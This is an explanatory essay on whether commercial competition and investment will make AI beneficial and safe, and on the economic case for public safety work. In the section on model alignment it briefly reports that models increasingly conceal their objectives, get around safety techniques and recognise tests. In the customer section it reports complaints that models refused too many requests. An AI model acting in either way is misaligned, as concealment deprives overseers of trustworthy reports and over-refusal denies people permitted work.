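# Whether Commercial Investment and Competition Are Enough for Beneficial AI, and the Case for Public Safety Work

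## The question and what it turns on

AI safety policy deals with who should prevent AI from doing serious harm and who should pay for that work. Private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and they compete for customers, staff and investors. Some people hold that this competition will bring the benefits of AI to the public and also make the systems safe, because customers avoid dangerous products. Others hold that companies spend too little on safety because much of the harm from an accident or misuse would fall on people outside the company, and that governments should therefore fund safety work, require it or do it themselves. The European Union and California already require some safety steps by law, and Britain and the United States run public bodies that test AI models.

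### Who builds frontier AI, and with whose money

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, the trained programs behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and academia on its own produced one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. By country, the United States had 50 and China 30. The research group Epoch AI compiled the count and picks the models by hand, so it is not exhaustive, and "notable" is a wider category than "frontier". The academic share of frontier models is probably even smaller, since industry builds the models that take the most computing power to train.

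Building at this level is expensive. Five American companies plan capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other infrastructure, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which took the total from their earnings reports and calls. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Facebook's owner Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. The total is close to the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence in a year. Other counts are similar. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* gives more than $720 billion for the four largest spenders, about three times what they spent two years earlier. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*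 gives about $800 billion for a group that includes the data-centre builder Oracle but not SpaceX.

These totals cover buildings and equipment of every kind, though most of the money goes to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are not included because they are customers of the companies that are. The totals also don't show how much goes to safety.

Public spending on AI is much smaller. The US federal government spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI research and development, which has been flat for four years, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*. At the planned rate for 2026, the five companies would spend that much in about a day and a half. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, and about $3.7 billion in European public contracts over the same period. It puts private investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025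 alone. Only a small part of the public money goes to safety. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the best-funded public tester of AI models, has about £66 million a year and its US counterpart $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

### What safety work consists of

Safety work is research, testing and protective measures meant to stop AI systems from causing harm, including harm their makers did not intend. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider disruption, for example of jobs.

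Safety researchers who work on interpretability try to work out which calculations inside a model produce its answers, so that they could tell an honest model from one that has only learned to look honest. Testers find out what a finished model can do. Before release, they may check whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers often use test results to choose safeguards, which are protections around the model, such as a filter that blocks requests about a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and added safeguards before releasing them.

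AI companies mostly set their own safety rules. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such measures remain voluntary. Testing has become less reliable because models can more often tell a test from real use, and designing better tests is now a research problem in its own right.

Inside each company, safety work also competes for computing power with paying customers and with capability research, which aims to make AI models able to do more. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that must divide its computing power among all three, so more for safety means less for capability research or customers.

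### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about competition and AI usually mix three claims. The benefits claim is that private money and competition will bring AI's benefits to the people who could use them. The safety claim is that the same forces will make AI safe. The public-work claim is that public safety work, which a government pays for, requires or carries out, would improve on what companies do by themselves.

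In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said "The market forces are already there" and concluded that no new laws were necessary, according to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*. At the same event he called safety an engineering problem, not a legal one, according to *Уся галузь ШІ виступає за регулювання й сповільнення*, from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive similarly said market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe. Zuckerberg also said that any lab that neglects alignment, the work of making a system do what people intend, will fall behind.

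Market forces can push companies towards safety but do so too weakly, or reduce some dangers much more than others. A company loses users if its chatbot insults them. It is much less clear that it loses as much by neglecting a rare danger to people who never bought the product. *How profits can drive AI safety*, a Transformer article sympathetic to business, still concludes that the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned systems, are unlikely to be solved by profit alone and require public investment.

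A person can therefore accept the benefits claim and reject the safety claim. Carmakers, for example, competed to sell a very useful product, and the United States still passed a law in the 1990s requiring airbags in every new car, at a cost of several hundred dollars each, as Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* recounts. Khomyn makes the economic case for this position in *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*. Each developer collects the rewards of moving fast but bears only a fraction of the harm if it gets safety wrong, so market incentives alone will probably leave AI, however useful, less safe than would be best for society.

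Someone can equally consistently reject the safety claim and still doubt the public-work claim. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race between labs, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. If they are right, neither the market nor one government acting alone will make AI safe, because that government's rules would not bind competitors in other countries. A case for public action therefore needs evidence both that companies neglect some danger and that a government, with the staff and knowledge it actually has, would do better.

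### The economic terms

Five terms from economics recur in the dispute. An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. *Adam Smith meets AI doomers* uses the example of a noisy bakery. Suppose quieter machines would cost the baker $20 a day, and each of 100 neighbours loses a dollar's worth of sleep a day to the noise. Quiet would be worth $100 a day to the neighbours, but the baker would pay the $20 and receive none of that benefit, and so keeps the old machines. Externalities can also be good. The financial historian John Turner, whom Mint cites, points to the railway boom of the nineteenth century, which left society with useful infrastructure even where investors did badly.

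A market failure occurs when each firm acts sensibly for itself but the result is worse for society than it could be. A baker who bought the quiet machines would have to charge more for bread, and customers would go to a cheaper shop, knowing that one loaf makes no difference to the noise. Everyone acts sensibly, but the street is $80 a day worse off than it need be. The neighbours might be able to strike a bargain with the baker because so few people are involved. Bargaining is far harder when the people at risk live all over the world and nobody knows beforehand which of them an AI system will harm.

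A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who do not pay. A street lamp is the usual example. Everyone can walk under it for free, so no single resident has much reason to buy one. Khomyn calls AI safety a public good, which is true of some of it, such as a published method for detecting deception in models. But a filter that keeps one company's chatbot from embarrassing the company is not a public good, and the company has good reason to pay for it.

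A spillover is a benefit that others, including rivals, get from research they did not pay for. For example, US public agencies funded the early internet for a small community of scientists, and businesses, including online shops, later built on it. The Atlantic Council similarly traces deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, to federally funded university laboratories.

Government failure occurs when public action leaves things worse because of poor information, politics or capture by interested parties. For example, a town council might ask the largest bakery to help draft its rules on bakery noise. If the resulting rule requires equipment that only that bakery can afford, its competitors close and bread costs more. AI regulation could fail in the same way. Stanford HAI found that industry supplied 37% of the witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress in 2025, up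 from 13% in 2017. Industry is now the largest group of witnesses, though this does not prove capture, because the companies also hold much of the expertise. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" over timing, in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### The camps, and what a government can do

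The market camp, whose most prominent advocates are Huang and Zuckerberg, holds that competition and engineering will make AI safe without new laws. Economists who share Khomyn's reasoning want governments to set mandatory standards, including independent tests before release. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) calls on US states to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. Another group, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, favours pacing, which means deliberately slowing development of the strongest models so that safety work can keep up. Sceptics of government accept that companies may fall short but expect public bodies to do no better.

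A government that decides to act can pay for safety work, through grants or by giving researchers access to computing power. This support matters most for research that no company expects to profit from. A government can also do the work itself, as the US does through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models and has completed more than forty evaluations. Or it can require safety work by law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

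The remaining option is to make companies pay for the harm they cause, through lawsuits, taxes or compulsory insurance, and let them find the cheapest way to avoid it. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* compares this to pollution and unsafe products, where protecting the public became good business once governments made companies absorb the costs. This approach is weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and Khomyn warns that insurers may not be able to cover the liability either.

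Judging between the camps means taking the three claims in turn. The first step is to establish which benefits the market delivers and which it leaves out. The safety claim takes longer because it depends on what customers, investors and courts reward, who bears the cost of harm, why rivals race, and what companies have done when safety conflicted with a release date. The next step is to compare how much companies spend on safety with how much would be enough. If there is a shortfall, the question is whether companies could close it by restraining themselves together. Only then does it make sense to choose what governments should pay for, require or do, and to check that choice against the record of existing public bodies.

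## Which benefits the market delivers and which it leaves out

The benefits claim is the easiest of the three to test, because the products are already on sale. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a year after its launch, and now has more than 1.2 billion, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. More than 100 million people have a paid account, either through a personal subscription or through their employer. The rest, roughly nine users in ten, pay nothing. Since August 2026, free users have been able to send unlimited text messages to a recent model, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

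### Falling prices

AI of a given quality has also become much cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running standard tests of science, mathematics and programming on models sold between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a job that cost $100 would cost $1 to $4 two years later.

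Better algorithms explain the largest part of the fall in prices, about a factor of three each year, and cheaper chips explain some of the rest. To find the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues compared closed models with open-weight ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no seller can charge much more than the running cost. Prices fell somewhat faster for closed models, which suggests that competition was reducing their makers' profit margins. Much of that competition comes from China. The Atlantic Council notes that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% to 30% of use during 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models.

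By contrast, the strongest models became three to eighteen times more expensive to run each year, because they grew larger and did more reasoning before they answered.

### What the tools are worth to the people who use them

Since most users pay nothing, sales figures miss most of what they gain. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what that person pays for it. To estimate it, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for one month in exchange for a sum of money, picked at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, they calculated that a month's access was worth $124.50 on average in March 2026. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion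 a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The growth since March came from new users, as the average user valued the tools slightly less than before.

That average depends heavily on a minority of keen users. Half of users would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12% of respondents refused even $500. If everyone valued chatbots at $11, the total would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. The question was also hypothetical, and people usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so companies could not have collected close to $172 billion. But respondents may have overlooked the AI inside search engines and other products, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate also ignores harm to other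 people and any skills that users lose.

### Business use, science and the limits of adoption figures

Businesses have become very large customers of AI companies. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, took in $17 billion last quarter and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

Spending can rise without much benefit, however. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive." That is harsh, because a saving of a few per cent can be worth having and AI may improve a product without making it cheaper. But the same article describes a company that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's models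 in a single month, and revenue figures don't distinguish such a mistake from real demand. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, in Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), says that building data centres has had a large effect on the US economy but that there has been no very large effect on productivity so far.

Some gains are easier to measure. Two Harvard researchers, Gary King and Steven Worthington, run a service that pays academics to review draft papers. They compared 134 of its reviews with reviews of the same papers by Anthropic's Claude. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. The sample is small, but the human reviewers were well paid and the researchers had expected to find good reasons to keep them. King and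 Worthington also warn that AI reviews may push papers towards conventional ideas, which would help each author but make science as a whole more uniform.

Companies' user counts are also not always comparable. OpenAI reports weekly users while Google and Meta report monthly ones, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24 points out in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Someone who asks one question a month counts as much in a monthly total as a programmer who uses the model all day. Adoption figures can also understate the benefit, since a patient can gain from a drug that AI helped to design without ever opening a chatbot.

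### Why developers keep so little of the value

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the consumer surplus with the estimated $14.2 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned from consumers worldwide in 2025. Even if all that money had come from Americans, the companies would have collected only about 8 cents of each dollar of value that American users received. The companies' revenue has grown quickly since then, so their share may now be higher.

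Inventors usually keep only a small share of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators since the Second World War have kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. They capture about 7% at first, but that share shrinks as rivals offer something similar, because the price falls towards the cost of production and buyers keep the difference. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

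Nordhaus asked whether the share prices of internet companies around 2000 made sense. Their value had risen by about $6 trillion in five years, which would have been reasonable if they could keep 90% of the value they created. Furman has a similar doubt about AI companies today. Investors seem to expect one or two winners to take most of the market, as Google did in search and Facebook in social networking. But people had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas someone can use Claude while their friends use ChatGPT, and switching between them is fairly easy.

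Low capture is good for customers and is the strongest evidence for the benefits claim, but it also gives companies too little reason to invest in things that society would value. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) estimates how much society gains from research and development. In its thought experiment, the United States stops all such work for one year and permanently loses that year's growth in income per person, about 1.8%. At a 5% interest rate, this loss is worth 36% of one year's income (1.8 / 0.05). The country would save the 2.7% of income that it spends on research and development, so each dollar spent brings a benefit of about $13 (36 / 2.7).

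With more cautious assumptions, such as long delays before research produces benefits, Jones and Summers still find a return of at least $4 per dollar spent. They attribute nearly all growth to innovation spending, which is debatable. They also estimate the average return on all research, and the return on an additional dollar could be much lower.

### A useful tool that no company would build

Suppose an AI tool could help village clinics spot tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Developing it would cost $25 million: $7 million for the model and $18 million for clinical trials, approval and staff training. Running it would cost $2 per patient. It would serve 500,000 patients a year for ten years, and earlier treatment would be worth $40 to each of them. The total value would be $200 million and the total cost $35 million, so society would gain $165 million.

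But the clinics can afford only $3 per patient. Over ten years the company would collect $15 million and spend $10 million running the tool, leaving $5 million toward $25 million of development costs. It would lose $20 million, so it does not build the tool.

The company may lose money even with richer customers. Suppose hospitals in a wealthy country would pay $30 per patient for the same tool. The company makes $14 million in the first year, after running costs. Rivals then copy the tool, rely on the trials the company paid for, and push the price down to the running cost of $2 per patient. The company never recovers the remaining $11 million of its costs. A patent that kept rivals out for one more year would make the project profitable. A patent wouldn't help the village clinics, which are too poor to pay more, but a grant of $20 million would let the company break even there.

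Drug companies face the same choice. Only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs that came to market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, according to *Drug development for neglected diseases* (Trouiller et al., 2002).

### Basic research

Basic research is even harder to profit from, because anyone can use a published idea and the first product may be decades away. According to the Atlantic Council, deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, both came out of federally funded university laboratories. Companies also contributed, as when AT&T's Bell Labs built neural networks that read handwritten digits around 1990. But public money supported the field through long periods when it had little to sell, and private money then paid for the huge computers used to turn the ideas into products.

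The federal AI research budget has stayed flat at about $3.3 billion a year. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised larger budgets for the main science agencies, but Congress then gave them much less than that. University researchers who have access to AI chips typically have one to eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands. In 2024 the government started the National AI Research Resource to share computing power and data with researchers, but the Atlantic Council says researchers still struggle to get enough.

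Companies now do a great deal of research themselves, so a flat government budget does not prove that the country spends too little. But companies have the most reason to do research when they can see a product coming from it. The Atlantic Council lists interpretability and methods for checking that AI systems work as intended as examples of research that may lack a commercial motive.

### Who receives the gains

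Markets can make a country richer without spreading the gains widely. American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Corporate profits reached a record 13.2%, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures the workers' share differently, put it at 52.9% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947.

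AI cannot explain most of this decline. The workers' share peaked at about 58% in 1970 and then fell for decades as unions shrank, production moved abroad and a few very productive companies took more of the market. Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) makes the same point, although it lists the AI boom among the possible causes of the latest fall. The workers' share also leaves out some of workers' gains, such as free chatbots and the rising value of stocks in their retirement accounts.

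These gains look small beside the shift in income. The US economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so one percentage point of national income is worth over $300 billion, well above the estimated total consumer surplus from chatbots. Jason Draho of the bank UBS expects investors to receive more of AI's future productivity gains than workers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that very capable AI could make growth easy and sharing it the main difficulty. His company benefits when people believe its technology is so powerful, but this is an unusual warning for a seller to give. To spread the gains, he suggests wage insurance, tax incentives for employers to keep staff and, if many jobs disappear for good, a tax-funded basic income.

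### Distrust

Distrust may also keep people from using AI that would help them, though the evidence for this is thinner. In US Census data, AI adoption is 38% in the information sector, 13% in manufacturing and 8% in transport. The Atlantic Council attributes slow adoption partly to old equipment and poor data. It also argues that people have less reason to trust AI when few industries offer useful examples, so low adoption may cause distrust as well as result from it. Public hostility to data centres is easier to see, and Amodei thinks it mostly reflects wider worries about jobs and money.

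When distrust keeps people from using AI, a single company has limited power to fix it. One developer's accident can make customers wary of every chatbot, and a developer that earns the public's trust also helps its rivals. Trust in AI is therefore partly a public good. How much customers will pay for a safer product is a separate question.

### How far companies and cheaper models can fill the gaps

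Companies pay for some public benefits themselves, such as free chatbots and open-weight models. Anthropic has promised substantial funding for its policy proposals on job losses and has pledged to cover increases in electricity prices that its data centres cause. Some of this spending also helps the business, since free users may later subscribe. The rest is voluntary, and a company can stop it when money is short. Furman argued in a Harvard Kennedy School (2025) interview that corporate social responsibility should not replace government action.

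Furman also suggests that better AI models may be like faster cars. A few people need to go 500 miles an hour, but for everyone else that is no better than 100. The best model will matter for cybersecurity, military uses and some advanced research, while most people can use something much weaker and cheaper. If Furman is right, the market can deliver most everyday benefits without anyone winning the race to build the best model, and falling prices will make some neglected uses affordable.

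But today's cheap models depend on earlier, expensive ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that on a difficult science test, the price of achieving the highest scores fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Ordinary users therefore benefit later from progress at the frontier. Cheaper models also don't reduce costs that have little to do with AI. In the tuberculosis example, even if the model cost nothing to build or run, trials, approval and training would cost $18 million, and the clinics could pay only $15 million.

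Amodei expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, but a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence from AI simulations they would accept in place of some animal tests and human trials, so that the new candidates don't overload the system.

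## What customers, investors and courts pay companies to make safe

The safety claim relies on incentives that exist, to some degree, in most industries. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), whose authors all worked at OpenAI, was one of the first papers to explain carefully how these incentives apply to AI. Customers who can tell how safe a product is will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it. A company that sells dangerous products damages its reputation and may face lawsuits and stricter regulation. If markets worked well and everyone knew how much harm to expect from each product, companies would spend as much on safety as is best for society. No real market meets those conditions, but some come close enough that people rarely worry about the products' safety.

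### Business customers

Demand from business customers is the strongest argument that the market will reward safe AI. A company that uses an AI model to write code or answer customers pays for the model's mistakes, so it wants a model that behaves predictably. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said, "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*.

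Anthropic's sales fit her argument. Under the heading "Safety leads to sales", a Fortune profile describes how Anthropic became "the AI company for business". Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Two customers, which many observers believe to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Buyers that large can run their own tests and have the bargaining power to insist on changes.

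But Anthropic may have grown because its models are good at programming, and its reputation for safety may have added little. Customers' reaction to its Mythos and Fable models is more informative. Anthropic released them with safeguards against misuse and required some business customers to let it store their data for monitoring. Customers complained that the models refused too many requests. Anthropic is now trying to loosen some safeguards and has introduced a way to monitor use without storing data, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the data rules among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter.

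Customers wanted a model that did their work without mistakes. They were much less willing to accept refusals and lost privacy to prevent other people from misusing it. Their complaints may still have improved the safeguards, since a filter should not block harmless requests, and the new monitoring system may catch as much misuse as the old one.

### A model that does what its user wants

Some safety work also improves the product. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult people or give reckless advice. A coding assistant that ignores its instructions is dangerous and annoying, so its maker would want to fix it even if it didn't care about safety.

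This works only when the user wants something harmless. A model that faithfully follows a criminal's instructions is a better product for the criminal. What users enjoy can also be bad for them, and someone whose chatbot reinforces a delusion may remain a satisfied customer for months. The New Republic notes cases in which chatbots drew people into delusions or persuaded them to follow fatal medical advice. Anthropic acknowledges that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood".

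Customers can also reward a model that only appears to be aligned, since they have little chance of telling the difference if its developer struggles to. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline.

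### Reputation and the share price

An accident can cost a developer far more than the damage it causes. Estimates of Anthropic's value at its stock market listing ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so a 5% fall in the share price after an accident would cost shareholders $75 billion to $100 billion. In an interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes says a failure could hurt shareholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers.

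Anthropic describes these dangers at length in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. About 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The length is weak evidence of good conduct, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Shareholders care about harm to other people mainly when it also costs the company money.

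Trust in AI is partly a public good, so part of the harm from a careless company's mistake falls on others. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could hurt its business even if its own models did nothing wrong.

Caution can also damage a company's reputation. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government, a very large customer, use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

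### Courts

People harmed by a careless company can usually sue under existing law, without a special AI law. Anthropic accepts that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The prospect of paying damages should make a company careful before anyone is hurt.

Liability works only up to the amount a company owns. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's reading of the filing, so it could pay for almost any ordinary accident. But a large enough disaster would cost more, and Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

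A court also needs to know who was at fault. If a travel agency builds a chatbot on a developer's model and the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency may blame the model, and the developer may blame the agency's setup. Askell and colleagues add that some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to any one company.

### Laboratories that raise money on a promise of safety

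Investors have also funded companies that promise safety from the start. Leading AI researchers have left large companies to found "neolabs", which put long-term research ahead of immediate sales. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Private investors are evidently willing to fund research that may earn nothing for years.

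The best-known neolab is Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. It describes its aim as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks and still does what they intend. It has reportedly raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. If The Economist's total includes all of that money, Safe Superintelligence accounts for about a third of it.

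Most of the others have different aims. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes Humans&, which is building AI to help people work together; Periodic Labs, which wants to automate scientific research; and Flapping Airplanes, which is looking for new ways to train models. The $23 billion therefore measures private interest in AI research, of which safety is one part.

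Even at Safe Superintelligence, outsiders cannot tell how much of the money pays for safety work. The company has said little about its research, and Nvidia's investment will help the company increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Nvidia sells chips, so it has reason to want AI laboratories to grow whether or not they make AI safer. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder, said on a podcast only that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them.

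Anthropic is the older and larger example. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it gave too little attention to safety, and they have since raised $141 billion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors accepted these terms, which shows that a commitment to safety need not deter them.

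However, in an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said that Anthropic's safety work made things harder. If customers and investors fully paid for that work, the pressure would be easier to bear. Safety work may pay off later, once buyers have learned which companies to trust, but a company has to survive until then.

### The argument that faster progress is safer

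Some people go further and argue that rapid progress itself makes AI safer. In *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please!, the writer James Pethokoukis concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." He relies on *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Stanford economist Philip Trammell. They argue that faster progress shortens the time people spend with a dangerous technology before a safer version arrives, and that it makes societies richer and so willing to spend more on safety. Risk would therefore rise at first and then fall, as pollution has in some industrial countries.

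The first half of the argument depends on whether the risk comes from the passage of time or from each new stage of AI development. Suppose AI must pass through ten stages before it is safe. If each year on the way carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 18% over 20 years and about 5% over five. But if the danger comes from the untested abilities that each stage brings, and each stage carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total is about 10% at either speed. If hurrying doubles the danger of each stage, the total for the fast route rises to about 18%, and the slow route is safer.

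The second half doesn't support leaving safety to the market. In the paper, a planner who decides for the whole society becomes willing to pay more for safety as income grows, and such a planner is much closer to a government than to a group of competing companies. Aschenbrenner also warns that international competition could make the race to superintelligence extremely dangerous, and he wants developers and government agencies to work together on security and oversight. The Stanford economist Charles Jones is more cautious in *The AI Dilemma*. He finds that people who dislike risk should accept very little danger of extinction for higher incomes, though they might accept more if AI helped them live much longer.

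### How much safety a company will buy

These incentives push companies towards safety, and a simple example illustrates how far. Suppose a company trains an AI product on safety examples, which are sample situations that teach it how to behave. Each example costs $1, and the product causes harm worth $100 million divided by the number of examples. The harm is then $100,000 with 1,000 examples and $10,000 with 10,000.

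A company that pays for all the harm will buy 10,000 examples, because after that one more would cost $1 and prevent about $1 of harm. It then pays $20,000 in total, half for examples and half for harm, which is the lowest total possible.

If the company bears only a quarter of the harm and other people bear the rest, it buys 5,000 examples. The next one would prevent about $4 of harm but save the company only about $1, which is what the example costs, so it stops there. The harm is now $20,000, and the harm and the examples together cost $25,000, which is $5,000 above the minimum.

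A company that bears a quarter of the harm still buys half the ideal amount of safety, because the first few thousand examples prevent so much harm. A company that bears just 1% buys 1,000 examples, which remove 99.9% of the harm that a single example would leave. It counts in the market's favour that even weak incentives can lead companies to pay for cheap and obvious precautions, but they do not lead companies to pay for expensive ones. A company that bears none of the harm has no financial reason to buy any precautions.

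### Competition along the supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a more realistic market. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider first pays for general safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee for the model, adds safety training suited to its own business and competes for customers. When the chatbot makes a mistake, the firm bears the cost through fines or a damaged reputation. That cost falls as a power of the number of safety training examples.

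When the provider does little general training, each firm wants a total of (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)) examples. Here b is the cost of accidents, A is how much a rise in costs cuts the firm's profit, λ is the price of an example, and β is how quickly more examples reduce accidents. In the example above, β is 1, λ is $1 and b times A is $100 million, so the firm buys 10,000 examples, the square root of 100 million.

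Competition raises A. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can offer better prices and take customers from other agencies. The agency gains a lot from this, but much of its gain is its rivals' loss. If all the agencies were run to maximise their combined profit, they would ignore the customers they took from each other and spend less on safety. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five firms, β equal to 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, each firm buys about 53% more safety examples than would maximise the industry's profit.

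More competition does not always mean more safety, because each extra competitor also leaves every firm with fewer sales and less profit to protect. In the same scenario, going from two firms to five cuts the number of examples each firm buys by about 17%.

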